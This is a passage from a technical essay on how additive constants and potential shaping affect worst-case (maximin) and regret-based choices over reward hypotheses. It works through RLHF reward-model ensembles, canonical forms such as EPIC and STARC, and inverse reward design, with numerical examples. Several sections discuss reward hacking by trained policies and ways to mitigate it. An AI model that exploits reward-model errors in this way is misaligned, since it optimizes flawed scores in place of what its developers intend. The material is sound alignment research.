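Their formula applies the minimum directly to the scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, objected that if different reward models settle on different constants, the median and the minimum of their scores are "meaningless". They therefore added a small penalty to the training of each model, proportional to

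(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

where y⁺ is the preferred response and y⁻ the rejected one. A model can reduce this penalty to zero by shifting both scores, without changing the gap between them. If it does so in the example, model 1 scores A and B at 1 and −1, and model 2 scores them at −0.5 and 0.5, whatever the constants were before. The minimum then selects A. Reward models that learn from ratings of single responses, such as whether a summary is factual, don't need the penalty because the ratings determine the level of their scores.

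Even so, Eisenstein and colleagues found that the minimum performed worse overall than the mean, the median and the mean minus the standard deviation. They also found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the members can make the same mistake. Adjusting the constants does not correct a shared mistake. The two groups used different data and models, so their results do not show how much the constants contributed to the minimum's performance.

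These ensembles take a minimum for each response, which is slightly finer than a minimum for each prompt. With the adjusted scores, a coin toss between A and B averages 0 under both models, whereas A alone scores −0.5 under model 2, so a minimum for each prompt would favour the coin toss. A minimum for each response gives A −0.5 and B −1, so it favours always choosing A.

### How much the constants vary

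Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring heads with the same data on one shared language model. On the preferred responses in four benchmark datasets, the variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14. Different constants added to the heads' scores could account for this spread, so they also measured how much the gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores varied across heads. This gap varied substantially, which shows that the heads differed by more than constants.

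The constants may still have differed. If each score is the true score plus a prompt constant and an independent error of equal variance, the variance of a single score comes from the constant and one error. The constant cancels in the gap between two responses' scores, so the variance of the gap comes from two errors. The variance of the constants is therefore the variance of a single score minus half the variance of the gap. The training method that Banerjee and colleagues propose keeps a language model closer to its starting point wherever the scores vary more, so differences between constants would restrict the model even on prompts where every reward model has the same gaps between responses.

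Putting all the reward models on a common scale does not solve the problem if the adjustment is the same for every prompt. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out that a model can have the right average over many prompts and still score all responses to some prompts too high and all responses to others too low, like the potential that averaged zero over the kitchen and the lobby. They show that these per-prompt constants do not change which response the ensemble mean selects. But the constants raise the average measured disagreement between models by their variance, which makes disagreement a less reliable warning sign.

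A formula from Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, helps explain why the mean is safe and the minimum is not. They combine the scores r_i into

−β log Σ_i w_i exp(−r_i/β),

where w_i is the weight on model i. A very large β gives the mean and a β near zero gives the minimum. Cutting off an expansion of the formula after two terms gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

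Adding a constant C_i to model i has the same effect on the choice as multiplying its weight by exp(−C_i/β). With β = 1 and equal weights, adding 2 to model 2 reduces its share of the total weight from 50% to about 12%. As β grows, the multiplier approaches 1 and the constant stops mattering, while as β approaches zero, even a small constant changes the relative weights by a large factor. Hahami and colleagues say that the formula needs a reward model that gives a distribution of scores with well-calibrated uncertainty. For any finite β, the models also need a common zero on each prompt.

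### Removing the constants

Some recent methods set that zero explicitly. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* splits the comparison data among the members of an ensemble. Before taking the minimum, it subtracts from each member's score that member's average score on responses to the same prompt in the other members' data. This average is available only for prompts that occur in those data, so it can't set the zero for a new prompt.

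*DARC* (2026) can handle new prompts because it normalizes each reward model's scores using the candidate responses, subtracting the model's mean score over them and dividing by the standard deviation. The zero point therefore depends on which responses are candidates. Suppose we add a response D to the two-model example, with a score of −5 from model 1 and 4 from model 2, and only subtract the means. With the new means, the lowest scores are about −1.7 for A, −0.7 for B and −4.7 for D. Adding D changes the worst-case choice from A to B, even though D itself ranks last.

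The need for a zero is most obvious when an adversary can choose any reward function that fits the comparisons. It could lower every score for a prompt by the same amount without worsening the fit, so the worst case would be extremely low for every policy. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prevent this by subtracting the average reward of a baseline policy, which cancels the constant on every prompt. They suggest using the distribution of preferred responses in the data as the baseline. Their adversary is also penalized for fitting the comparisons badly.

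Subtracting per-prompt constants can discard useful information if developers also compare scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used reward models to select the top-scoring 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts. When they subtracted each prompt's average score, estimated from separate reference responses, the human-rated helpfulness of the selected set fell for all six of their main models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. The fall was largest for a model trained on comparisons. Such training does not determine the constants, but this model's constants evidently contained some information about which prompts had good responses.

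Choosing between responses to one prompt doesn't require that information. Developers can therefore subtract the constants before taking a minimum within a prompt, and keep the original scores for selecting data across prompts.

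## Hypothesis sets drawn in the space of rewards

So far, the agent has had a fixed list of hypotheses, and shaping one of them has changed the returns under that hypothesis. Instead of listing hypotheses, designers often start from a single base reward function and treat every reward function within some distance of it as a hypothesis. Shaping then also affects which reward functions are in the set.

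### Distance from a base reward

Suppose we measure the distance between two reward functions by their largest difference in expected reward for any state and action, and the set contains every function within 5 of the office robot's cans-only hypothesis, the base. The quiet-office hypothesis gives 3.6 points less reward for searching and 0.4 less for waiting, so it is in the set, although it ranks the two actions in the opposite order from the base. Shaping the base with the potential of 20 on a high charge lowers the expected reward for searching on a high charge by 14 and raises the reward for recharging by 18. The shaped function ranks every policy as the base does, but these changes put it outside the set.

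Designers who shape the base and then draw the set around the shaped version avoid this problem. Gadot and colleagues prove that when the hypotheses are all the reward functions within a distance α of a base, the worst-case return of a policy is

J₀(π) − α‖d_π‖,

where J₀ is the return under the base and d_π is the policy's list of discounted visits to each state and action. The way we measure distance determines the norm ‖·‖. For ordinary Euclidean distance, for example, it is the length of the list d_π. Shaping the base changes J₀(π) by the same offset for every policy and leaves the second term alone, so the maximin choice stays the same. If the set consists of several such balls, each around its own base, the offsets of the bases matter just as they do in a list.

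Even a single ball can give odd results, because it contains some shaped versions of its base. When distance is the largest difference between two reward functions, ‖d_π‖ is the sum of the discounted visits, which is 1/(1 − γ) for every policy. Every policy then loses the same amount in the worst case, so maximin optimizes the base. With a radius of 5 around the cans-only hypothesis, the worst-case return is 25 − 50 = −25 for search-and-recharge and 10 − 50 = −40 for waiting. Both returns come from the reward function that gives 5 points less than the base for everything, which in an endless task is the base shaped with a constant potential of 50. The quiet-office hypothesis is also in the set but has no effect on the choice.

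Under minimax regret, the agent does hedge over the same ball. If these are the only two policies, the largest regret is 85 for searching and 115 for waiting. An agent that can choose between them at random before each run will search in 57.5% of runs.

### Sets that contain every shaped version

We could try to treat shaping-equivalent reward functions alike by including all of them in the hypothesis set. A learner also gets such a set if it keeps every reward function that fits a softmax expert's demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues showed that these demonstrations can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by potential shaping.

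All policies tie under maximin with such a set. For any policy π and any hypothesis i, the set contains versions of i with return J_i(π) + b for every number b, however negative, so the worst case for every policy is minus infinity.

The obvious repair is a common limit on the potentials. Suppose the set contains only those versions whose average start potential is at most 50. Each hypothesis can then lower its returns by up to 50 points, and the worst-case return of a policy is

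min_i J_i(π) − 50.

This ranks the policies as maximin did before we added shaped versions. In the grid example, E now has a worst case of 20, A has 40 and B has 10, so the agent picks A. But if we had started with a version of hypothesis 2 that already had an offset of 25, the worst cases would be 45, 40 and 10, and the agent would pick E. With the limit, the choice again depends on which version of each hypothesis we wrote down.

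Suppose instead that the set contains every shaped version under which no route returns less than zero. Shaping can then lower all returns under hypothesis 1 by up to 60 points, at which point B returns zero, and all returns under hypothesis 2 by up to 70 + c, at which point E returns zero. The lowest returns are 0 for E, 20 for A and 0 for B, whatever c is. The choice no longer depends on the version we began with, because the lowest version of each hypothesis gives its worst route a return of zero.

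This makes the choice depend on bad options. If we add a useless route that returns 0 under hypothesis 1 and 90 under hypothesis 2, hypothesis 1 can no longer fall. The lowest returns become 0 for E, 20 for A and 25 for B, and an agent that doesn't randomize switches from A to B. Minimax regret has a similar weakness, but a new option affects it only if that option is the best under some hypothesis.

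### Removing the duplicates

A hypothesis set can treat the shaped versions of a reward function alike by including all of them or by keeping only one. Liu and colleagues, who set the offset to zero as described earlier, keep only one in their work on reward-robust reinforcement learning. Their aim is to make the search for the worst reward function more efficient.

Liu and colleagues first prove that the usual sets contain duplicates. If a set contains a small ball around some reward function, it also contains shaped versions of that function, because a small enough multiple of any shaping term stays inside the ball. During training, an adversary moves through the set looking for reward functions that lower the policy's return. They argue that moving between duplicates should not change the return on average, but that noisy estimates make the adversary drift between them anyway, which wastes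 its steps.

Their remedy, which they call projection, replaces each reward function with the member of its equivalence class that is smallest by the same measure that defines the set. They prove that projection doesn't change any policy's lowest return over the set, and therefore doesn't change the maximin choice, because a reward function and its replacement give every policy the same return.

That step depends on the paper's convention that the potential separating a reward function from its representative averages zero over the start states. Without this convention, each representative has its own offset in expected return, and projection can change the maximin choice.

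The convention also narrows what can count as a duplicate. The paper puts all shaped versions of a reward function in one class, whatever their potentials. But if R and R + F differ by an offset of 5, no single representative can give every policy the same return as both. The theorem therefore needs smaller classes, whose members differ only by potentials that average zero at the start. Two versions with different offsets are then in different classes, so the projection that the theorem guarantees to be harmless keeps both in the set.

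### Two actions and one reward

Liu and colleagues illustrate the projection with a small problem. The agent starts in a state with two actions, which give rewards r₁ and r₂ and lead to the same second state. Each reward can be anything from 0 to 1, so the hypotheses fill the unit square. Shaping adds the same amount to both rewards, and only their difference, Δ = r₁ − r₂, affects how policies rank. Liu and colleagues suggest representing all reward pairs with the same Δ by either (Δ, 0), found by subtracting r₂ from both rewards, or (Δ/2, −Δ/2), whose average is zero. In both cases Δ runs from −1 to 1.

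Suppose first that nothing happens after the second state, so the reward for the action is the whole return. Let p be the probability of the first action.

| Hypothesis set | Return | Lowest return | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂ | 0 | all policies tie |
| (Δ, 0) | pΔ | −p | second action |
| (Δ/2, −Δ/2) | (p − ½)Δ | −\|p − ½\| | even mix |

The three sets contain the same differences between the actions, yet maximin gives a different result for each. In the unit square, the worst case is always that both actions have zero reward. In the second set, the second action always has zero reward, so it is safe by definition. Subtracting r₁ instead would have made the first action safe. Minimax regret selects the even mix in all three sets, because the largest regret is always the larger of p and 1 − p.

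Under the paper's convention, the start state must have a potential of zero, so only the potential of the second state can change r₁ and r₂. That potential also changes the agent's later rewards. If the agent stays in the second state forever and γ is 0.9, subtracting r₂ from the rewards for both actions adds r₂/9 to each later reward, and these additions are worth exactly r₂ at the start. For example, original rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 become 0.5 and 0, followed by rewards worth 0.4 at the start. The return is pΔ + r₂, which equals the original p r₁ + (1 − p) r₂, so the projection changes nothing and all policies still tie.

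But then the projected set is no smaller. To describe one of its members, we need both Δ and the later income r₂, which is as many numbers as before. The original square contains no duplicates under the convention, because any two points with the same Δ give every policy different returns. In this example the projection can shrink the set or preserve the worst case, but it can't do both. (If the original hypotheses also allowed the later income to vary freely, some of them would be true duplicates, and the projection could remove those safely.)

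The same problem affects an estimate of how much search the projection saves. Liu and colleagues consider a thin diagonal strip of the square where Δ is within 0.01 of 0.2. They estimate that finding a reward function within 0.001 of the worst takes about 16,000 evaluations in the square but only 20 after projection. But if the two rewards are the whole return, moving down the strip lowers every policy's return, so an adversary has a reason to search in that direction. Most of the saving comes from no longer searching for the lowest returns. A designer may well want to drop that search, but doing so changes the maximin problem.

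### Gains in training

The experiments mostly avoid this difficulty, because the main training method projects only the base reward function. For two common ways of measuring distance, Liu and colleagues show that the worst-case return equals

J(π, R_core) + λΩ(π) − ε,

where R_core is the projected base, λ and ε are constants that set the size of the hypothesis set, and Ω rewards the policy either for acting more randomly (the entropy version) or for staying close to a reference policy (the KL version). Projecting the base can add at most one offset, which is the same for every policy. The best policy is therefore the same with and without the projection, and any improvement must come from training that gets closer to it. For the same reason, it does no harm that the software only encourages a start potential of zero, with a small penalty, and does not enforce it.

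They compared training with and without the projection on eight tasks: five with simulated bodies or arms, two Atari games, and one in which a robot hand turns a pen. They measured performance by the original reward. Both the entropy and KL versions raised the return on every task. The average return across tasks rose by 17.6% in the entropy version and 39.0% in the KL version. In the KL version, the return more than doubled for a running robot called HalfCheetah but rose by only about 12% for a humanoid. Training took roughly 10–25% longer.

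In another test, the researchers added the removed shaping back. They trained on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, with rewards altered so that walking backwards could also earn reward, and then measured the return under the original reward. The return was −188 with the projected reward function, and it fell to −197, −207, −252 and −260 as they added back a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the shaping. All five reward functions rank the policies alike, so the fall shows that the potential made learning harder rather than changing the maximin solution.

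The choice of projection also mattered. On the same task, a projection that minimized the squared rewards and ignored the set's distance measure reached −199, while an untrained, random potential reached −226. Random potentials were less useful elsewhere, and in the entropy version they did worse than no projection on three of the five simulated-body tasks, including HalfCheetah (−362 against −314). The projection that minimized squared rewards beat the paper's own on the humanoid.

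One experiment did project the whole set. An agent learned to cross a small grid while an adversary altered the rewards within a Euclidean distance of 5 from the base. Without projection, a substantial share of the adversary's movement was potential shaping, and training settled at a lower worst-case return. This is the most direct evidence for the redundancy argument, but it is hard to interpret because the paper describes the projection first as using only potentials that are zero at the start, and then as removing all potential shaping. These operations differ at the experiment's discount factor of 0.99. Removing all potential shaping also prevents the adversary from lowering every return at once, so the worst-case return would rise even if the policy were no better.

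### Boxes of rewards

Minimax regret works on sets that contain every shaped version of a reward, but it still fails on some unbounded sets. Lazzati and Metelli's planning rule, which minimizes worst-case regret over the feasible set, has this problem. Their later paper, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), explains why the rule needs a bound on the rewards.

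In their example, an expert demonstrates one action in one environment, and the learner must act in another, where the actions have different effects. One reward function that fits the demonstration gives zero points in the start state and k points per step in a second state. Under this function, a learner that stays at the start in the new environment misses out on kγ/(1 − γ) points, and k can be arbitrarily large. Every other policy has a similar reward function that counts against it. The worst-case regret is therefore infinite for every policy, so minimizing it cannot determine which policy to choose.

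Within a single environment, only scale causes such divergence. If we add every positive multiple k of both hypotheses to the grid example, E has a regret of 25k under hypothesis 2, while A and B have regrets of 10k and 40k under hypothesis 1, so all three grow without bound as k increases. If we instead add every shaped version of both hypotheses, the regrets stay at 25, 10 and 40.

A softmax expert makes the difference especially clear. If the expert visits every state and we know how strongly it favours better actions (the number β), the reward functions that fit its policy π are exactly those of the form

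R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(S')] + (1/β) log[π(a|s) / max_a' π(a'|s)],

where S' is the next state and V can be any function of the state. The last term comes from the data and has a fixed scale. The rest is potential shaping with Φ = −V, averaged over the possible next states. In the expert's own environment, all these reward functions give a policy the same regret, so minimax regret needs no bound.

This protection is lost in a new environment. As with S'-redistribution, the terms in V cancel only under the old transition probabilities, and under new ones they can create real incentives. For example, the reward function that gave k per step in the second state made all policies equally good in the expert's environment, as pure shaping would, but in the new one it rewarded leaving the start.

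To keep the regrets finite, Lazzati and Metelli's worst-case rule considers only reward functions in a *box*, where the reward for each state and action lies between −1 and 1. The later paper argues that this rule may be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. It also notes that nobody knows what bias the box introduces compared with some other bounded set. The paper does show a bias when the agent averages over the box. A problem with two states and two actions has four deterministic policies, so equal treatment would make each one optimal for a quarter of the box. When γ is close to 1, one of them is optimal for only a sixth.

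Their alternative bounds the optimal values and the disadvantages of inferior actions separately. For a softmax expert, V then has the same range in every state, whatever the expert's policy is. They then average the reward functions in this set instead of taking the worst one, so positive and negative values of V cancel.

Bounds on the rewards themselves can admit a reward function but exclude a shaped version of it. Suppose engineers reject any of the office robot's hypotheses that gives an expected reward outside the range from −5 to 5. The cans-only and quiet-office hypotheses both pass, and minimax regret selects searching over waiting, with a largest regret of 3.5. If the cans-only hypothesis is instead shaped with a potential of 20 on a high charge, its expected reward is −10 for searching on a high charge and 18 for recharging, so the engineers reject it. Only the quiet-office hypothesis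 remains, and the robot waits. If the cans-only hypothesis is right, the robot loses 15 points by waiting. The potential cancels in every regret, but it still changes the choice by removing a hypothesis.

It is safer to include every shaped version of each reward before applying the bounds, because a class then drops out only if none of its members satisfies the bounds. For a finite list, engineers can get the same protection by keeping each hypothesis that has at least one shaped version within the bounds. They can check this with a linear program, because shaped rewards depend linearly on the potentials. The cans-only hypothesis would then pass with or without its potential.

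## Canonical forms and baselines as choices of zero

Canonicalization replaces each reward function with one standard representative of its class, so all shaped versions of a hypothesis become the same function. Researchers developed it mainly to measure how much two learned reward functions differ. Canonicalizing every hypothesis before taking the minimum also prevents potentials from changing the maximin choice. But each canonical form sets a zero for every hypothesis, and that zero differs between forms.

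### The worst gain over a baseline

Suppose a canonicalization only adds a potential, which it computes from the reward function itself:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΨ(s') − Ψ(s), where Ψ depends on R.

In an endless task, this lowers the return of every policy by E[Ψ(s₀)]. Writing b_i for this amount under hypothesis i, maximin on the canonicalized hypotheses becomes

choose π to maximize min_i [J_i(π) − b_i].

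The number b_i is a *baseline*, and the agent maximizes its worst gain over the baseline. Two canonical forms with the same baselines lead to the same choice, however much they differ at individual steps.

A baseline has to satisfy one condition. Let R' be R shaped with a potential Φ. Both must have the same canonical form, so each policy's gain must be the same under both: J'(π) − b' = J(π) − b. Since J'(π) = J(π) − E[Φ(s₀)], this requires

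b' = b − E[Φ(s₀)].

Shaping a hypothesis must lower its baseline by exactly as much as it lowers its returns. A fixed target, such as 80 points under every hypothesis, fails this requirement because shaping does not change it. Plain maximin fails for the same reason, since its baseline is always zero. The return of any particular policy meets the requirement, and so does a weighted average of several policies' returns. Conversely, every baseline that meets the requirement belongs to some canonical form, because we can take any canonical form and add a constant potential that moves its baseline to the desired value.

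### What each canonical form subtracts

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the values of a fixed reference policy π as the potential:

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') + γV^π(S') − V^π(s)],

where S' is the random next state. (Averaging over S' is a form of S'-redistribution, so it has no effect on returns.) Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), which cancels the potential. The baseline is E[V^π(s₀)], the return of the reference policy. Any policy will do, and in their experiments the reference acts at random. They add that V^π can even come from a different environment, for instance one that makes it easy to compute.

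If we use the optimal values instead, the baseline is the best achievable return. Each policy's gain is then minus its regret, so maximin becomes minimax regret. This form is not linear in the reward function, so it does not meet Skalse and colleagues' definition of canonicalization, but maximin does not need linearity. In the grid example, the best returns under the two reward functions are 100 and 95, which add to 195, but the best return under the sum of the reward functions is A's 180.

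Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced an earlier form as part of a distance measure called EPIC:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

Here S and S' are independent random states from one distribution, and A is a random action. To find the baseline, let h(s) = E[R(s, A, S')] be the average reward for a random transition out of s, and let m = E[h(S)] be the average reward for a transition between two random states. The formula then adds γh(s') − h(s) − γm to the reward. The constant −γm is potential shaping with a constant potential of γm/(1 − γ), so Ψ(s) = h(s) + γm/(1 − γ) and

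b = E[h(s₀)] + γm + γ²m + γ³m + …

This is the return of an imaginary run that begins in a real start state, takes a random action, jumps to a random state and goes on making random transitions forever. So, apart from the averaging over next states, EPIC's form is the value-based form for a random policy in an imaginary environment where every action moves the agent to a random state.

The fictitious run also includes rewards for transitions that cannot happen. Gleave and colleagues include these on purpose, since a transition that is impossible in training may be possible in deployment. But they can change the maximin choice for no good reason. Waiting never drains the office robot's battery, so the reward for waiting on a high charge and ending on a low one doesn't affect any return. With uniform distributions over the two states and three actions, adding 12 points to that reward under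 the cans-only hypothesis raises its EPIC baseline by 11. The choice between the two usual policies switches from waiting to searching when the cans-only baseline exceeds the quiet-office baseline by 7.5, so the added reward could cause the switch.

Planning with EPIC's canonical form also requires γ to be below 1. When γ = 1, no potential can produce the constant −m, so if m is positive, the constant acts as a penalty on every step and favours shorter runs.

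*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticizes EPIC for evaluating learned rewards outside the data they came from. Its alternative, DARD, uses transitions closer to ones that can occur. But Skalse and colleagues point out that one term in DARD's formula depends on the current and next states together, so that term is not potential shaping. They say it is unclear whether DARD's canonical form ranks policies in the same order as the original reward.

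DARD's canonical form may not preserve the ranking of actions. Suppose one action leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, and another gives 0.6 immediately and leads to a state that gives no reward. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 9 and 0.6. If impossible transitions have zero reward and the random actions are uniform, the returns under DARD's form are 0.45 and 0.6, each minus the same constant. The ranking reverses, so we can't use this form for planning.

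Another approach picks the member of each class with the smallest weighted sum of squared rewards. Jenner and colleagues prove that every reward function splits uniquely into a potential-shaping part and a *divergence-free* part, and the divergence-free part is this smallest member. In it, the weighted sum of rewards on transitions out of a state equals γ times the weighted sum on transitions into that state. If the shaping part has potential Φ, removing it raises all returns by E[Φ(s₀)], so the baseline is −E[Φ(s₀)].

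This baseline depends on how we measure size. For example, an endless task might have a single state, γ = 0.9, and three actions with rewards of 10, 0 and 0. Shaping can only subtract the same number k from all three rewards, which lowers every return by 10k.

| Quantity to minimize | k | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute rewards | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squared rewards | 3.33 | 33.3 |
| Sum of squares, double weight on the first action | 5 | 50 |
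| Largest absolute reward | 5 | 50 |

With equal weights, the sum of squares gives a baseline equal to the return of an agent that picks actions at random. In larger problems, this baseline can give some rewards negative weight, so it may not be the return of any run, even a fictitious one. Jenner and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose the weights. Skalse and colleagues prove that a unique smallest member exists when size is a weighted sum of squares, but warn that this may not hold for other measures.

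The baselines of the usable forms are as follows.

| Canonical form | Potential it adds | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Value-based (STARC) | values of a reference policy | return of the reference policy |
| Optimal-value | optimal values | best achievable return |
| EPIC | h(s) + γm/(1 − γ) | return of a random run with teleportation |
| Least-norm | −Φ, where Φ is the potential in R's shaping part | a number fixed by the norm and its weights |

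### Errors that matter only for maximin

A method can be good enough for comparing reward functions and still leave an offset that changes a maximin choice. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, study EPIC when it has only a small sample of the possible transitions. EPIC's formula removes a potential completely only if S and S' have the same distribution. Otherwise, a residue of γ(E[Φ(S)] − E[Φ(S')]) remains at every step.

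Suppose the cans-only hypothesis contains the potential of 20 on a high charge, and 60% of the sampled transitions start on a high charge but 50% end on one. The residue is 0.9 × (12 − 10) = 1.8 points per step, or 18 points over an endless run. EPIC compares canonical rewards by their correlation, which ignores constants, so this residue does not affect the distance. But for maximin, it is an offset almost as large as the one we wanted to remove.

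The value-based form avoids this residue but requires the reference policy's values, which Nyanhongo and colleagues consider too much computation for a quick comparison. In large environments, a neural network has to estimate them. Adding estimated values is still potential shaping, so errors in the estimates cannot change how a hypothesis ranks the policies. But if the estimate at the start state is 5 points too high, the baseline is also 5 points too high.

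Errors in estimating the distance between reward functions can be large. When Skalse and colleagues tested their distance on a simulated robot arm, the estimate for a reward function and a shaped version of it was about 0.90 instead of zero, compared with 1.38 for an unrelated random reward. They suspect the cause is that the distance adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase it. The distances were still in the expected order, which was enough for their purpose.

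The paper also proves that all its exact distance measures agree up to constant factors, whichever canonical form they use. Changing the form therefore has a limited effect on a distance but can completely change a maximin choice.

### Which route each baseline selects

The table shows the grid example under five baselines, where c is again the offset of hypothesis 2 and the agent can't randomize. Columns E, A and B show each route's worst gain.

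| Baseline | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | E | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of E | 100 | 70 + c | 0 | −10 | −40 | E |
| Return of A | 90 | 90 + c | −20 | 0 | −30 | A |
| Return of B | 60 | 95 + c | −25 | −5 | 0 | B |
| Route picked uniformly at random | 83.3 | 85 + c | −15 | 5 | −23.3 | A |
| Best return | 100 | 95 + c | −25 | −10 | −40 | A |

The offset c cancels in every row, so potentials no longer affect the choice. But the agent can still take any of the three routes, depending on the baseline.

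If the reference policy is Pareto-efficient, maximin always selects it or a policy with the same return under every hypothesis. This is because the reference's own gain is always zero, and no other policy gains under every hypothesis. If the reference is only weakly efficient, a policy that ties with it may be better under some hypotheses. The same reasoning explains why the right offsets can make maximin select any efficient policy.

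An inefficient reference, such as the random route, leaves room for improvement. The random route averages 83.3 under one hypothesis and 85 + c under the other, and A beats it under both. Maximin then finds the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the reference.

However, the random baseline depends on which routes are available. Suppose we add a route that returns −1,000 under hypothesis 1 and 80 + c under hypothesis 2. The random baseline becomes −187.5 under hypothesis 1 and 83.75 + c under hypothesis 2. Every original route now has a huge gain over the baseline under hypothesis 1, so only hypothesis 2 matters and the agent switches from A to B. Minimax regret still selects A, because the new route is not the best under either hypothesis.

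STARC's next step, which removes differences of scale, can cause the same switch. Skalse and colleagues divide each canonical reward function by a measure of its size, such as the gap between the best and worst achievable returns. In the grid example, that gap is 40 under hypothesis 1 and 25 under hypothesis 2. With the best return as the baseline, A's scaled losses are 0.25 and 0.2, and A wins because B's loss under hypothesis 1 is 1. The terrible route widens the gap under hypothesis 1 to 1,100, which shrinks B's loss there to about 0.04, and B wins.

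The return of one fixed policy does not have this weakness. Adding options does not change it, and shaping a hypothesis shifts it by the same amount as every other policy's return under that hypothesis, so the rule satisfies both column linearity and row adjunction. Milnor's argument for equal weights does not apply to the rule, because the rule depends on which policy is the reference, and his table does not include that information. Swapping two columns, as his proof does, usually changes the reference policy's returns.

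### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into the problem of the zero in 2017, before EPIC or STARC existed. In *inverse reward design*, each candidate for what the engineer Alice intended is a vector of weights w on features of the terrain, and a run ξ with feature totals φ(ξ) earns w·φ(ξ). The robot assumes that Alice was more likely to write a given proxy the better its behaviour on the training maps would score under her true weights:

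P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature total that the proxy produces in training, and β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot turns the expression into a probability by dividing it by its sum over all the proxies she could have written. Raising a candidate's scores by the same amount for every run multiplies the numerator and the sum by the same factor, so the level of each candidate's rewards does not affect the inference.

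The robot then samples several weight vectors and looks for the run whose worst-case score across them is highest. That choice does depend on the level. The paper's appendix illustrates the danger with two actions. If we shift all the features so that the second action's features are zero, that action scores zero under every weight vector. The robot then takes the second action unless the first is better under every sampled vector, so the shift makes the second action the reference policy. Making the first action's features zero instead can reverse the choice.

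The researchers tried three reference points. One set the features of the start state to zero, so that all the candidates give that state the same reward. They note that the robot then stays where it is, or tries to, when the candidates disagree strongly. If the robot can stay there, the baseline is the return from staying, and the robot's caution is another case where the worst-case choice is the reference policy because that policy is efficient.

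Another reference point was φ̃, the average features from training, which makes the robot fall back on behaviour like that produced by the proxy in training. This baseline comes from a different map, so it cancels a potential only if the potential has the same average at the start of both maps. If a hypothesis has a potential of 10 at the start of the training map and 4 at the start of the new one, shaping lowers the baseline by 10 and the returns by 4, which leaves an offset of 6.

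The last was

log ∫ exp(w·φ(ξ)) dξ,

where the integral covers all possible runs. Subtracting it turns a run's score into the log-probability that an approximately optimal agent with weights w would choose that run. With a single start state, shaping lowers every run's return by the same amount and lowers this quantity equally, so it passes the test for a baseline. When a few runs are far better than the rest, it is close to the best return, and the planner behaves much like minimax regret. When all runs have similar returns, it is close to their average plus a constant, as with the random baseline.

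They also compared taking one minimum over the whole run with taking a separate minimum at each step:

whole run: choose ξ to maximize min_w w·φ(ξ)

each step: choose ξ to maximize Σ_t min_w w·φ(s_t).

A preliminary test tried all the combinations on two kinds of problem, one where lava was new to the robot and one where two sensors that had agreed in training began to disagree. The choice of minimum made the biggest difference, and taking it at each step was substantially more robust. Among the reference points, the average training features did best. The researchers attribute this to the test maps being so similar to the training maps that the robot could usually find a run much like those it knew. They expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

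They attribute the advantage of the per-step minimum to sampling. A whole-run minimum works well only if one sampled vector captures the worst case for every type of terrain at once. With a minimum at each step, one vector can supply the worst case for lava and another the worst case for grass. The advantage may therefore shrink with more samples. A per-step minimum remains sensitive to potentials, because subtracting the same reference features at every step cannot cancel a shaping term that varies from state to state.

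The main experiment used maps with 5% lava and compared this kind of planning with taking the proxy literally. The cautious robot entered lava less often, even when it had no lava feature and received only a list of 50 numbers for each cell. It did worse when Alice's proxy relied on a classifier that covered only the familiar types of terrain. These results show that caution can work with a sensible zero, but they do not show how well it would work when the hypotheses contain different potentials.

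*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) later used the expert as the reference. It can score a policy by its return minus the expert's under each candidate, then maximize the probability-weighted average score over the worst share of the candidates. If the expert takes route E and only the worst case counts, the learner also takes E. With equal weights on the two hypotheses and the average taken over the worst 80%, A scores (0.5 × −10 + 0.3 × 20)/0.8 = 1.25 and E scores zero, so the learner takes A. In this example, the learner switches from E to A once the share exceeds 75%.

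A follow-up, *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), notes that uncertainty about a feature's weight drops out when the learner and the expert encounter that feature equally often. The baseline therefore makes it riskier to enter areas that the expert did not visit. In practice, the expert's return usually has to be estimated from a sample of demonstrations, so an offset from shaping can remain. For example, suppose the robot starts half its days in the kitchen, where the potential is 5, and half in the lobby, where it is −5. If seven out of ten demonstrations begin in the kitchen, shaping lowers the estimated baseline by 2 points but leaves the robot's expected return unchanged.

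*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes subtracting a reference in its summary of the 2017 method, but its own planner does not do so. The planner uses either the lowest reward in each state or the mean minus a multiple of the variance, both of which depend on the level of each candidate's rewards.

### Candidates that agree about a reference policy

The correlated-proxies method of Liu and colleagues, which trains policies by maximin to prevent reward hacking, builds the baseline into its set of candidate rewards. Over a reference policy's visits, all the candidates have the same correlation r with the proxy, the same mean M and the same standard deviation V. The mean is the reference policy's return multiplied by 1 − γ, so the reference policy has the same return under every candidate. Maximizing the worst-case return is therefore the same as maximizing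 the worst-case gain over the reference policy.

They derive a formula for a policy's worst case:

M + V [ r z − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − z²) ].

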